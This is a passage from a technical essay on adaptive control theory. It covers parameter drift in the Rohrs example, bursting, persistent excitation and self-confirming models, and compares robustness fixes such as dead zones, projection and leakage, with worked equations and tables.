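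When the neglected dynamics were less well damped, the parameters did not have to drift as far before the loop failed. With a disturbance of only $0.1\sin 8t$, they drifted more slowly, but the loop failed in about the same time. Others had suggested low-pass filters as a remedy, but filtering the plant's output left the basic problem in place, and filtering the error only lowered the frequency at which a command could destabilize the loop.

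The wording of the conclusion softened over three years. The conference paper said the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control. The 1985 version accepted their use where the designer can guarantee stability by some other means, such as switching to a backup controller already known to be stable.

### The replies

The journal printed a friendly commentary by Karl Johan Åström, the co-author of *Feedback Systems*, directly after the paper. Åström thanked Rohrs for "sticking your neck out as a young Ph.D.", but he thought the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem and offered a different explanation. He had a point, because the integrator in an ordinary cruise controller also has infinite gain (a constant error makes its output grow forever), and engineers use it without trouble.

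His own diagnosis starts from the command. A constant command contains enough information to determine one parameter, and the controller was adapting two. In the Rohrs example, the plant's steady output matches a constant command whenever

$$k_r = 0.5 - k_y$$

The ideal pair $(1.5, -1)$ satisfies this, but so do $(5.5, -5)$ and the unstable pair $(20.5, -20)$. In steady state, the error is the same at every point on this line, so nothing holds the parameters in place and a small disturbance can move them from one end to the other.

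A sine wave carries two pieces of information, an amplitude and a phase, and so fixes both parameters. The property at issue is persistent excitation, meaning signals that keep varying richly enough to identify every unknown. The frequency matters as well. Setting the closed loop equal to the reference model at a single frequency $\omega$ gives two equations for the two gains, with these solutions:

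| Frequency (rad/s) | $k_r$ | $k_y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | $-1.26$ |
| 8 | 1.28 | $-5.11$ |
| 16.1 | About 0 | About $-17.0$ |

At 1 radian per second, the matching gains are close to the ideal ones. At 8, they are further from ideal but still stable, which fits the run that did not fail. At 16.1, the only matching gains are at the edge of instability. The calculation ignores the small constant part of the command. Åström therefore recommended a command that varies slowly enough to avoid exciting the neglected dynamics and is large enough to outweigh the noise.

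Anderson, in the 2005 survey cited earlier, also attributed much of the instability to poorly chosen inputs. He added that strict positive realness is a sufficient condition for stability, so a loop whose plant lacks it is not guaranteed to be stable but may still work. In the run at 8 radians per second, for example, the loop began with a lag of 133 degrees at that frequency and did not fail.

These replies explain the simulations better than the infinite-gain argument does. They also refute the thesis's strongest claim, that any such controller will probably become unstable in practice. But "poorly chosen" is a strange description of the run with a command of zero, because holding an output steady is one of the most common jobs in control. A designer who adds a sine wave to the command to keep the parameters from drifting disturbs the output the controller is supposed to hold steady. The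 scalar example is even harder to dismiss, because the controller adapts only one parameter and that parameter still drifts.

Rohrs and colleagues had anticipated part of the reply. They pointed out that the commands that destabilised their system were sufficiently rich by the usual measure, so richness alone could not prevent the instability. They also doubted that richness would give much protection, since the modelling error or disturbance that a well-excited system can survive "may be extremely small". Designers also have no control over the disturbances, even if they restrict the commands.

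Åström conceded that it is fair to question whether the designer can count on a suitable command. For cases where the designer cannot, he suggested monitoring how informative the signals are and, when they are not informative enough, either adding test signals or switching off the adaptation. He summed this up as the common-sense rule "don't fit a model to bad data". His suggestion is close in practice to the safety nets that Rohrs and his co-authors had asked for.

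### Slow-drift instability

Neither side had a condition that separates safe signals from dangerous ones. Riedle and Kokotovic found one in 1984 for controllers whose parameters change much more slowly than the plant's signals, and *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) gave a self-contained proof of it.

For a single parameter the criterion is simple. Let $H$ describe how the loop responds to changes in the parameter, and break the signal that drives the adaptation into sine waves, with strength $|\varphi_i|^2$ at frequency $\omega_i$. Slow adaptation is stable if

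$$\sum_i |\varphi_i|^2\,\mathrm{Re}\,H(j\omega_i) > 0$$

and unstable if the sum is negative. The real part of $H$ is positive at frequencies where the loop lags by less than 90 degrees and negative where it lags by more, up to 270. This extends the result for the MIT rule, where the average push on the parameter depended on the cosine of the lag. The older proofs required every term to be positive. The criterion requires only that the good frequencies outweigh the bad ones.

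The Rohrs plant illustrates the boundary. Suppose $k_y$ stays fixed at its starting value of $-0.65$ and only $k_r$ adapts. The lag reaches 90 degrees at about 4.1 radians per second, so faster signals push adaptation toward instability, while slower ones counteract them. If the command mixes sine waves at 1 and 8 radians per second, adaptation is stable as long as the faster wave's amplitude is less than about 2.2 times the slower one's. Above that ratio, $k_r$ drifts away.

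This shows that Anderson was right on the point of logic, because a loop without strict positive realness can be stable with the right signals. It also justifies Rohrs's alarm. Kokotovic and colleagues stress that the drift can occur even with persistently exciting signals and the smallest adaptation gains, and that feedback systems with fixed parameters show nothing like it. Slower learning only delays the failure, as with the MIT rule, and richer signals may cause it if the added frequencies are the wrong ones.

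The theorem has a crucial restriction that the signal driving the adaptation must be bounded and must not depend on the plant's state or on the parameters. This is true when only $k_r$ adapts, because the driving signal is then the command, which comes from outside the loop. But when $k_y$ adapts, the driving signal is the plant's output, which changes with the parameters. For a full adaptive controller, the criterion therefore holds only near a solution on which the signals already behave well, and a large enough drift can carry the system beyond what any proof covers.

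## Bursting, and what data from a closed loop cannot show, 1985 to 2005

In simulations by Rohrs and his colleagues, parameter drift ended with the loop failing permanently. Other adaptive controllers held the output steady for a long time, broke into violent oscillation, settled down, and later did it all again. Engineers call this bursting, and developers have since met something similar in language-model training. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, credit Anderson with first showing, in 1985, that an adaptive system can burst even though its signals stay bounded. Anderson attributed the bursting to commands that carried too little information.

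### One cycle of a burst

A first-order plant with two unknown numbers is enough to show the mechanism:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} + cy = bu$$

If the input stays at a constant value $U$, the output settles at $(b/c)U$. A plant with $b = c = 1$ and a plant with $b = c = 0.1$ both settle at $U$, though the second takes ten times as long. Once the output has settled, further measurements cannot distinguish the two plants, because the output then depends on $b$ and $c$ only through their ratio.

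Suppose that $b$ and $c$ are both really 1, that the set-point is also 1, and that the designer wants deviations from the set-point to die out at a rate of 2, twice as fast as they would without feedback. The controller has estimates $\hat b$ and $\hat c$, and computes its input from them:

$$u = \frac{\hat c}{\hat b} - k(y - 1), \qquad k = \frac{2 - \hat c}{\hat b}$$

The first term holds the output at the set-point and depends only on the ratio. The feedback gain $k$ depends on both estimates separately and equals 1 when they are correct.

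Suppose also that the controller is digital, reads the output ten times a second and holds its input constant in between. From one reading to the next, the plant then obeys

$$y_{n+1} = 0.905\,y_n + 0.095\,u_n$$

so each sample multiplies any deviation from the set-point by $0.905 - 0.095k$. The loop is stable while this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, which means that $k$ has to stay below about 20. The designer's formula for $k$ ignores the sampling and contains no such limit.

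Sensor noise constantly nudges the estimates. If a nudge changes their ratio, the model predicts the wrong steady output and the estimator corrects it. If the ratio stays the same, the prediction is still right and nothing pushes the estimates back. They wander along the line $\hat b = \hat c$, and one cycle might look like this:

| Stage | $\hat b$ and $\hat c$ | Gain $k$ | Factor per sample | Output |
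|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | Steady |
| Drift | 0.5 | 3 | 0.62 | Steady |
| Drift | 0.2 | 9 | 0.05 | Steady |
| Drift | 0.1 | 19 | $-0.90$ | Steady, but rings after any knock |
| Burst | 0.09 | 21.2 | $-1.11$ | Growing oscillation |
| Recovery | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | Steady |

The loop gets better for much of the drift. At a gain of 9, a deviation almost vanishes within one sample. The main warning sign is that the input becomes jumpier, because the gain $k$ also multiplies the sensor noise.

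At $\hat b = \hat c = 0.09$, a deviation changes sign and grows by 11% every tenth of a second, so it goes from 0.01 to 1 in just over four seconds. On the way, the output might reach 1.5. The controller then applies an input of $-9.6$, and the next reading is 0.44, while the drifted model predicts 1.40. This large error moves the estimates quickly. In the steady state every sample gives the same equation, but two different readings in a row give two different equations, which determine both unknowns. The estimates return to near 1, the gain drops, and the oscillation dies out. The samples then stop providing the information needed to determine both unknowns, and the estimates start to drift again.

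In *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, Hovd and Bitmead simulated the quiet part of such a cycle. Their plant had two unknown parameters, both equal to 0.7, and a constant input. The estimates began at 2 and 6, moved quickly to the line of pairs with the correct steady-state gain, and then drifted along it. According to Hovd and Bitmead, trouble starts when the estimates approach a model that no input could control. In the example above, that model has $\hat b = 0$, where the formula for $k$ divides by zero.

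### Persistent excitation

The condition that rules out this kind of drift is persistent excitation. Write the plant as $dy/dt = w^T\theta$, where $\theta = (c, b)$ holds the unknowns and $w = (-y, u)$ holds the signals that multiply them. The signals are persistently exciting if there are fixed positive numbers $T$ and $\delta$ such that, for every time $t$,

$$\int_t^{t+T} w(\tau)\,w(\tau)^T\,d\tau \;\geq\; \delta I$$

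If the parameter estimates are wrong by a small amount along a unit vector $v$, the resulting prediction error is proportional to $w^Tv$. The matrix inequality requires the integral of $(w^Tv)^2$ over every window of length $T$ to be at least $\delta$ for every such $v$. Every possible mistake in the estimates must therefore keep showing up in the predictions. Signals that are rich for the first minute and constant from then on do not satisfy this condition.

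In the steady state of the example, $w = (-1, 1)$. The estimates drifted along $(1, 1)$, the direction of an equal change in both parameters, and the dot product of this vector with $w$ is zero.

Engineers usually count frequencies instead of computing the integral. As in the Rohrs example, a constant signal determines one unknown parameter and a sine wave determines two, so $m$ sine waves of different frequencies are enough for $2m$ parameters. Hovd and Bitmead tested a plant with five unknown parameters, using a command made of two sine waves, which is enough to determine only four. Over two million samples, the parameter estimates drifted while tracking remained good.

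The condition conflicts with holding an output steady. The more steadily a cruise controller holds speed or a thermostat holds temperature, the less it can learn, and adding a test signal would disturb the output.

### Bursts when the command is informative

España and Praly showed that lack of information cannot be the whole explanation. They chose a system with a single unknown parameter, for which any constant command other than zero is persistently exciting:

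$$y_{t+1} = ay_t + u_t + d, \qquad u_t = -\theta_t y_t + r$$

Here $r$ is the set-point and $d$ a constant disturbance, such as a misaligned actuator might cause. The right setting is $\theta = a$. In terms of the parameter error $\psi = \theta - a$, the loop and its adjustment rule are

$$y_{t+1} = -\psi_t y_t + r + d, \qquad \psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{y_t\,(y_{t+1} - r)}{1 + y_t^2}$$

Without a disturbance, $\theta$ converges to $a$ for any set-point other than zero. With one, the adjustments stop only when the output equals the set-point, and putting $y = r$ into the first equation gives $\psi = d/r$. But each step multiplies deviations by $-\psi$, so the loop is stable only if $\psi$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. If the disturbance is larger than the set-point, the value of $\psi$ that gives a perfect output also makes the loop unstable. With a disturbance of 0.1, the possibilities are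 as follows:

| Set-point | $\psi$ for a perfect output | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Settles at the set-point, no bursts |
| 0.05 | 2 | May burst; the bursts probably fade into a steady oscillation |
| 0 | None | Bursts or other oscillations; some solutions grow without limit |

The word "probably" stands for a conjecture that agrees with their simulations. They proved that the signals stay bounded in the first two cases.

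The case of a zero set-point shows the stages of a burst clearly. While $\psi$ is small, the output sits near $d/(1+\psi)$, which is never zero, so the rule keeps raising $\psi$. It follows $(1+\psi)^3 \approx 1 + 3d^2t$, much like the slow drift in the Rohrs example. With a disturbance of 0.1, $\psi$ takes about 233 steps to go from 0 to 1, and with a disturbance of 0.01 it takes about 23,000. Above 1, the output alternates in sign and grows. Once it is large, the disturbance hardly matters, and the adjustment rule reduces to

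$$\psi_{t+1} \approx \frac{\psi_t}{1 + y_t^2}$$

An output of 3 cuts $\psi$ to a tenth of its value in one step. The loop is then stable again, the output shrinks, and the slow rise resumes. España and Praly point out that the robustness that keeps the signals bounded, and so ends each burst, also leads to the next one. They also found signs of extreme sensitivity to the starting conditions, so two runs that begin almost identically may burst at quite different times.

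Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* analyses nearly the same system, with a set-point of 1, an unmodelled offset of 0.9 and a true parameter of 1.5. The estimate settles at 2.4, which is badly wrong, yet the output matches the set-point exactly. The loop is barely stable. With the slow adaptation used in the paper, an offset of about 0.96 is enough to make the resting point unstable.

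He also describes a mechanism that involves random noise. Adaptation feeds sensor noise into the controller's parameters, and from there into the coefficients of the loop. He reduces this to one equation:

$$dx = (-dt + dw_1)\,x + dw_2$$

Without the noise $w_1$, $x$ decays at a constant rate and $w_2$ only perturbs it. With $w_1$, the rate of decay fluctuates, so $x$ sometimes grows for a while. The average of $x$ still goes to zero, but if the variance of $w_1$ per unit of time exceeds 2, the variance of $x$ becomes infinite. If the two noises are perfectly correlated, the bursts all go in one direction.

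In both Anderson's explanation and España and Praly's, a slow drift ends in instability, and a burst then undoes the drift. The explanations differ on how to prevent bursting. If missing information is the cause, a sufficiently varied command should be enough. In España and Praly's system, the command must also be large compared with the disturbance. They note that when both are close to zero, which is normal for a regulator, the behaviour can change drastically. Their example has only one parameter and constant signals, so its exact threshold doesn't carry over to other systems. The general point still holds, because a small command can be persistently exciting and yet be dominated by the disturbance.

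### How large a burst can get

Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that a large class of estimators cannot avoid bursting. His result covers any algorithm for the model $y = w^T\theta^* + d$ that keeps its estimates within a known set $M$ of possible parameters and finds the true parameters when the signals are rich and there is no disturbance. He makes no assumptions about how the algorithm works internally.

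The proof constructs two phases. Pick the point $\theta_0$ in $M$ that is farthest from the truth. In the quiet phase the signal $w$ varies richly but is very small, so small that $w^T(\theta_0 - \theta^*)$ never exceeds the permitted disturbance $\delta$. Let the disturbance equal exactly that quantity. Then

$$y = w^T\theta^* + w^T(\theta_0 - \theta^*) = w^T\theta_0$$

The measurements are identical to those of an undisturbed plant whose true parameter is $\theta_0$. Since the algorithm gets the right answer for that plant, it must converge to $\theta_0$ here too. In the second phase the signal jumps to its full size in the direction of the error, and the prediction fails. Repeating the two phases forever gives a largest recurring error of

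$$\|w\|_\infty \max_{\theta \in M}|\theta - \theta^*| + \delta$$

where $\|w\|_\infty$ is the largest size the signal reaches. For example, suppose that the one unknown parameter is 1, that the designer knows only that it lies between 0 and 3, and that the signal can reach 10. A disturbance of at most 0.01 then allows errors of 20.01. Making the disturbance ten times smaller means that the quiet signal must also be ten times smaller, but the burst still reaches 20. Halving the range of possible parameters would do far more good.

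A similar argument works without a disturbance if the plant changes slowly. While the signal is zero, the true parameter can move from one end of $M$ to the other without affecting the data.

Tsakalis also simulated a complete controller. The plant was a pure integrator, $dy/dt = u + d$. For 85 time units the command was small and the disturbance was $-5y$, limited to a magnitude of 0.5. The adaptive controller treated the disturbance as part of the plant and moved towards feedback of $+4y$, which gives the intended response while the disturbance is present. Then the disturbance stopped and the command rose to 1 for 15 time units. Without the disturbance, feedback of $+4y$ makes the output grow about 55-fold per time unit. The controller burst at the start of each 15-unit interval, and the bursts did not die away over repeated cycles.

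The small command in this simulation contained two sine waves, more than enough to identify two parameters, but these rich signals helped the controller learn the wrong plant accurately. This is a worst case that requires a disturbance to fit the algorithm's weakness and stop at the worst moment, which ordinary wind or friction will seldom do. The theorem is much more troubling where something chooses the disturbance, because it can then choose the worst case.

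### A model that fits only the present controller

Drift occurs when the data do not determine the unknown parameters. Anderson's 2005 survey also covers a failure that occurs without drift. An engineer runs the plant under one controller, fits a model to the data, designs a better controller for the model and installs it. The new loop then behaves very differently from the prediction.

Consider the plants

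$$P_1 = \frac{1}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{1}{(s+1)(0.1s+1)}$$

The second has an additional lag of a tenth of a second. With a controller that multiplies the error by a gain $k$, the two closed loops are

$$\frac{k}{s + 1 + k} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k}{0.1s^2 + 1.1s + 1 + k}$$

Suppose the command steps from 0 to 1. At a gain of 1, both outputs settle at 0.5, and on the way there they never differ by more than about 0.06. An engineer with slightly noisy data would reasonably choose the simpler model. The differences appear as the gain rises:

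| Gain | Final output of both | Overshoot of $P_1$ | Overshoot of $P_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | None | None |
| 10 | 0.91 | None | 14% |
| 100 | 0.99 | None | 58% |

At a gain of 100, $P_1$ settles within a few hundredths of a second, while $P_2$ oscillates at 31 radians per second for most of a second. A further lag of 0.02 seconds, which would be even harder to notice at a gain of 1, makes the loop unstable at any gain above about 67.

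A low-gain loop responds slowly, so its data come mostly from slow signals and show little of how the plants differ in their response to fast ones. Whether a model is good therefore depends on the controller. Plants that behave alike at high gain can also behave differently at low gain. At a gain of 100, $1/(s+1)$ and the unstable plant $1/(s-1)$ give the nearly identical closed loops $100/(s+101)$ and $100/(s+99)$. At a gain of 0.5, the first loop is still stable but the second is unstable.

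The remedy is to change the controller in small steps and to refit the model after each one. How small a step has to be depends on the present loop. Let $T$ be the response of the plant's output to a signal added at its input while the loop is running:

$$T = \frac{P}{1 + kP}$$

If the engineer changes the gain by $\Delta$, the loop is certain to stay stable if $|\Delta|\,|T(j\omega)|$ is less than 1 at every frequency. This is a case of the small-gain theorem, which says that a loop of stable parts cannot become unstable if a signal always comes back smaller than it went in. $T$ is useful because the engineer can measure it under the present controller, without guessing how the plant would behave under the next one.

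For $P_2$ at a gain of 1, the largest value of $|T|$ is 0.5, so any increase of less than 2 is safe. The engineer can raise the gain to just under 3, measure again, and then go to just under 7 and to about 14.7 in the same way. At a gain of about 10, the overshoot is visible but still harmless, and the engineer can add the missing lag to the model. As a loop approaches instability, the peak of $T$ grows and the permitted steps shrink. An engineer who jumps from 1 to 100 does not have this protection. The method needs accurate measurements of $T$ at all frequencies that matter, which again means adding test signals.

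### Switching among several models

Adapting in small steps may be too slow for an aircraft with a damaged control surface. In multiple-model adaptive control, the designer lists plausible models of the plant in advance, with a controller for each. A supervisor compares the models' predictions with the measured output and switches to the controller for the model that predicts best.

This is fast, but the comparison again depends on the controller in use. If the supervisor has both $P_1$ and $P_2$ on its list and is running a gain of 1, the two models predict almost equally well, and noise may determine which one the supervisor chooses. If the controller for $P_1$ has a gain of 100, wrongly choosing $P_1$ sets off a large oscillation. Much as in a burst, the oscillation then makes the right model obvious, and the supervisor switches back.

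Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, add a second supervisor that uses no model. It lets the adaptive algorithm pick a controller from a finite list, runs that controller for a trial period, and compares the size of the plant's inputs and outputs before and after, with recent values counting for more. The controller passes if

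$$\text{size after} \;\leq\; \gamma \times \text{size before} + l$$

where $\gamma$ is less than 1 and the allowance $l$ makes room for disturbances. A controller that fails comes off the list. If the list becomes empty, the supervisor restores all of it, with longer trials and a larger allowance.

They proved that the measured signals stay bounded if at least one controller on the list stabilises the plant and the disturbances and sensor noise are bounded. The designer doesn't need to know the bounds. Each time the list empties, the trials get longer and the allowance larger, so a stabilising controller must eventually pass, and after some point no more failures occur.

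They tested the supervisor on the Rohrs plant with the disturbance that had caused slow drift and failure, $0.5\sin 8t$. Dividing the two gains into a grid gave about 2,500 candidate controllers, and the supervisor found a stable one after two switches. But the theorem puts no useful limit on what happens before a stable controller is found. Rosa and colleagues warn that if a bad controller makes the output grow quickly and the trials are long, the loop may be useless in practice even though it is stable in theory. The supervisor also evaluates controllers by the measured output, so it would accept one that kept the measurement small even if the real output was not.

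### Wrong models that their own data confirm

A burst or a bad switch makes an adaptive controller's mistake visible, but a controller can also settle permanently on a wrong model without any sign of trouble. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, found this in systems that move randomly between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the controller's action. The controller has a finite list of candidate models, each with its own policy. At every step, it picks the model that makes the history so far most probable and follows that model's policy.

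The estimates converge, but not always to the truth. If $p^*$ is the real system, $p_\infty$ the final model and $\pi_\infty$ the final policy, then

$$p_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s))$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$. The model is right about what happens under the policy in use. It may be wrong about every action the policy never takes. Engineers call this the closed-loop identification problem.

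A commuter can make the same mistake. Suppose she expects the main road to take 30 minutes and the back road 40. She takes the main road every day, and it always takes 30 minutes. The back road takes only 20, but she never finds out because every trip she makes matches her expectation. Her measurements are accurate, and more trips on the main road will not correct her estimate of the back road.

The same can happen in the linear systems of the earlier sections. Let

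$$x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t + \text{noise}$$

with a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step. If the controller's model is $a = b = 1$, the best policy for that model is $u = -0.618x$. The data then show that each state is on average $1 - 0.618 = 0.382$ times the previous one. But a plant with $a = 0.444$ and $b = 0.1$ behaves in exactly the same way under this policy, since $0.444 - 0.0618 = 0.382$. If that is the real plant, its input has a tenth of the supposed effect, and the best policy would push about a eleventh as hard. The controller pays 30% more than necessary, and its predictions are perfect.

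Whether a learner ends up in such a trap depends partly on luck. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite results showing that estimates can converge to false values with positive probability. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain why self-confirming models err toward pessimism. Such a model correctly predicts the cost of the policy in use, which is the best policy for the false model but may not be the best for the real plant. The lowest cost possible under the false model is therefore at least as high as the lowest cost possible in reality. In the example, the two costs are 1.62 and 1.24 times the variance of the noise. An over-optimistic model does not last, because the controller acts on it and gets a higher cost than the model predicted.

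One way out is to probe. The controller can add a little noise to its input or break the feedback loop from time to time, and both cost performance. Campi and Kumar instead use the direction of the error. Their estimator chooses the model that minimises

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\|x_s - Ax_{s-1} - Bu_{s-1}\|^2 + \mu_t\,J(A,B)$$

The sum measures how badly the model fits the data, and $J(A,B)$ is the lowest cost achievable if the model is true. Among models that fit about equally well, the second term favours those with the lowest achievable cost. Its weight $\mu_t$ has to grow without limit, or the second term would eventually become negligible beside the sum, but more slowly than $\log t$, or the second term would outweigh the data. They proved that for almost every plant in a known bounded set, the long-run cost is then the lowest possible.

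The idea is still in use. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, point out that many reinforcement learning systems have the structure Borkar and Varaiya studied, in that they fit a model to their experience and then train a policy inside it. Adding a bias towards rewarding outcomes to one such system, DreamerV3, raised its average score on a set of Atari games from 97% to 153% of the human level. The bias made no difference on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known to be hard to explore.

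The pessimism argument concerns the cost as the learner measures it. If the sensor under-reports the cost of one policy, a self-confirming model of that policy can predict a lower cost than any policy actually achieves, and the measurements will never contradict it. A bias towards models that predict low costs would make the learner more likely to find such a policy and keep it.

Some errors that the data cannot reveal are harmless. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, call an error invisible if data collected under the best policy cannot reveal it, and harmless if, to a close approximation, it does not raise the cost of the controller designed from the model. In the linear example, an error in $a$ and $b$ is invisible if it leaves $a + bK$ unchanged, where $K$ is the feedback gain. Such errors do harm if the cost function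 penalizes the input, as above. Without that penalty, the best gain is $-a/b$, which cancels the state completely. Small invisible errors then change $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the gain, stays correct.

The difference affects regret, the total loss beyond that of a controller that knew the plant from the start. When all invisible errors are harmless, a short period of exploration is enough, and the expected regret over $T$ steps grows no faster than $\log^2 T$. Vignola and colleagues also proved that near a plant with harmful invisible errors, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, so the best guarantee for a run a hundred times as long is at least about ten times as large. The bursting controller's formula had one part that invisible errors didn't affect and another that they did. Its constant input used only the ratio of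 its two estimates and stayed correct throughout the drift, but its feedback gain used them separately and eventually made the loop unstable.

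## The robustness fixes and what their theorems guarantee

An engineer could stop drift by letting the adaptation gain fade until the parameters freeze. Ortega, Praly and Landau (1985) rejected such schemes, because an adaptive regulator is supposed to follow a plant that keeps changing. The fixes that engineers adopted keep the adaptation running but restrict it. Annaswamy and Fradkov write many of them in one form, as the original adjustment rule minus a correction:

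$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = (\text{original rule}) - h(e, x, \theta)$$

They compare the correction to anti-windup, which stops an ordinary controller's running total from growing out of control.

The scalar drift example is a good test of these fixes. Its plant is $dx/dt = x - kx + d$, and its gain adapts by $dk/dt = x^2$. When the neglected lag is included, with $m = 0.05$, the loop is stable only for gains between 1 and 19. In this test, the gain starts at 5 and the disturbance is a constant 0.1.

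### Dead zones and projection

Peterson and Narendra proposed a dead zone in 1982. The controller stops adapting while the error is small:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \begin{cases} x^2 & \text{if } |x| > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example $x$ stays close to $0.1/(k-1)$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the gain climbs to 6, where $x$ reaches 0.02, and stops there.

A controller that tracks a reference model needs a carefully chosen width. Add a disturbance no larger than $D$ to the first-order error equation of the early stability proofs. Outside the dead zone, the Lyapunov function then satisfies

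$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -ae^2 + ed \;\leq\; -|e|\,(a|e| - D)$$

which is negative whenever $|e|$ exceeds $D/a$. A dead zone at least that wide prevents drift. In a narrower one, the disturbance alone can hold the error outside the zone and keep the parameters moving, even if they started at their ideal values. The designer therefore has to know $D$. The price is that the controller never corrects an error smaller than $\varepsilon$, even when there is no disturbance and the parameters are to blame.

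Projection, which Kreisselmeier and Narendra published in the same year, limits the parameters instead. The designer chooses a set that contains the ideal values, and the rule cancels any change that would take the parameters outside it. In the example, the gain stops rising when it reaches $k_{\max}$. The stability proof still holds because the ideal value $k^*$ lies below $k_{\max}$, so a further rise in $k$ would only have increased the term $(k - k^*)^2$ in the Lyapunov function.

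Praly (1983) points out that projection requires only a prior bound on the parameters, which a computer imposes anyway, and that it leaves the control objective unchanged. But the parameters can still drift to the edge of the allowed set, so every value in the set has to be safe. With $k_{\max} = 10$ the example settles at $x = 0.011$. With $k_{\max} = 30$ projection would still bound the gain, but the real loop would fail once the gain reached 19.

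*Towards a Performance Theory of Robust Adaptive Control* (Sanei, 2003) compares the performance of the dead zone and projection, which depend on different prior knowledge. A designer who greatly overestimates the disturbance makes the dead zone too wide and tolerates needless errors. With projection, overestimating the range of the parameters leaves their estimates more room to drift.

### Leakage

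Leakage, the correction that Ioannou and Kokotovic added, needs neither bound. It pulls the gain back at a rate proportional to its size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - kx + d, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = x^2 - \sigma k$$

Here $\sigma$ is a small positive number, no larger than 1. To prove boundedness, take $V = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(k-2)^2$. The value 2 appears only in the proof, and any number above 1 would do. Differentiating gives

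$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -x^2 + xd - \sigma k(k-2)$$

Two elementary inequalities deal with the terms of uncertain sign:

$$xd \leq \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}d^2, \qquad -k(k-2) \leq 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(k-2)^2$$

If the disturbance never exceeds $D$, it follows that

$$\frac{dV}{dt} \leq -\sigma V + \tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + 2\sigma$$

So $V$ falls whenever it is above $D^2/(2\sigma) + 2$, and neither the state nor the gain can grow without limit. For $D = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.01$ that level is 2.5, so in the long run the gain stays under about 4.3, far below the dangerous value of 19.

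The price is an error that persists with no disturbance at all. Setting $d = 0$ and both rates of change to zero gives two kinds of resting point. At $x = 0$ and $k = 0$ the plant is uncontrolled and unstable. The others are

$$k = 1, \qquad x = \pm\sqrt{\sigma}$$

and they are stable. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the state settles 0.1 away from its target, although the original rule would have brought it to zero. Leakage keeps lowering the gain unless an error raises it, so the controller needs a permanent error to hold the gain up.

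Karafyllis and Krstic (2023), in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain*, give the general version for a class of nonlinear plants. With the adaptation gains set to 1, their inequality is

$$\frac{dW}{dt} \leq -Q(x) - \sigma(1-\lambda)|\hat\theta - \theta|^2 + \frac{\sigma}{4\lambda}|\theta|^2 + \frac{d^2}{4c}$$

where $W$ is the Lyapunov function, $\theta$ the true parameters and $\hat\theta$ the estimates. $Q$ is positive away from the target, $c$ is a design constant, and $\lambda$ can be any number between 0 and 1. The last two terms determine how large the remaining error can be. One of them contains the unknown parameters, so the designer knows that the error will end up bounded but not how large it will be.

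Bursts can also remain. Suppose a gust has driven the gain in the example to 5 and then stops, and that slight vibration keeps the state from falling below a millionth. Almost nothing now opposes the leakage. With $\sigma = 0.01$, the gain falls below 1 after about 160 seconds, and the plant becomes unstable. The state grows unnoticed for most of another minute and then bursts to about 0.4, four times the steady offset. A burst is short enough that leakage hardly matters while it lasts, and the original equations then give

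$$x^2 + (k-1)^2 \approx \text{constant}$$

The peak of the burst is therefore roughly how far the gain has fallen below 1. Without further disturbance, the bursts shrink towards the steady offset, but another gust can restart the cycle.

One common variant applies leakage only when the parameters exceed a chosen size. This removes the steady offset if the ideal values are below that size. Another pulls the parameters towards the designer's best guess instead of zero, so the offset depends on how wrong the guess is. Annaswamy and Fradkov note that leakage-type corrections are equivalent to regularization in machine learning, which adds a term to the loss that penalizes large parameters.

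Narendra and Annaswamy weighted the leakage by the size of the error:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = x^2 - \nu|x|k$$

The pull now vanishes along with the error. Without a disturbance, a gain that starts at 5 stays near 5, and $x$ goes to zero. The designer needs no bound on the disturbance. But the point $k = 1$, $|x| = \nu$ is also a stable resting point, so a controller that starts with too low a gain may still settle there, with $x$ offset from zero.

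The following table shows the results of applying these fixes to the same plant, starting from $x = 1$ and $k = 5$. The last column gives the results without the disturbance or the vibration.

| Fix | Setting | Final gain, $d = 0.1$ | Final error, $d = 0.1$ | Final error, $d = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Passes 19 after about 53 hours | Loop fails | 0 |
| Dead zone | $\varepsilon = 0.02$ | 6 | 0.02 | 0 |
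| Projection | $k \leq 10$ | 10 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Leakage | $\sigma = 0.01$ | 1.75 | 0.13 | 0.1 |
| Leakage | $\sigma = 0.0001$ | 5.3 | 0.023 | 0.01 |
| Leakage | $\sigma = 0.000001$ | Passes 19 within four days | Loop fails | 0.001 |
| Error-weighted leakage | $\nu = 0.01$ | 3.7 | 0.037 | 0 |

The failure with very weak leakage is consistent with the proof. On the idealised plant, the gain would have settled at about 22, which is bounded, as the proof guarantees. The neglected dynamics make 22 too high. Likewise, *Robustness of the combined model reference adaptive control* proves global stability for a more elaborate controller with each of four such corrections, provided the external perturbations are bounded.

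### Excitation as a fix

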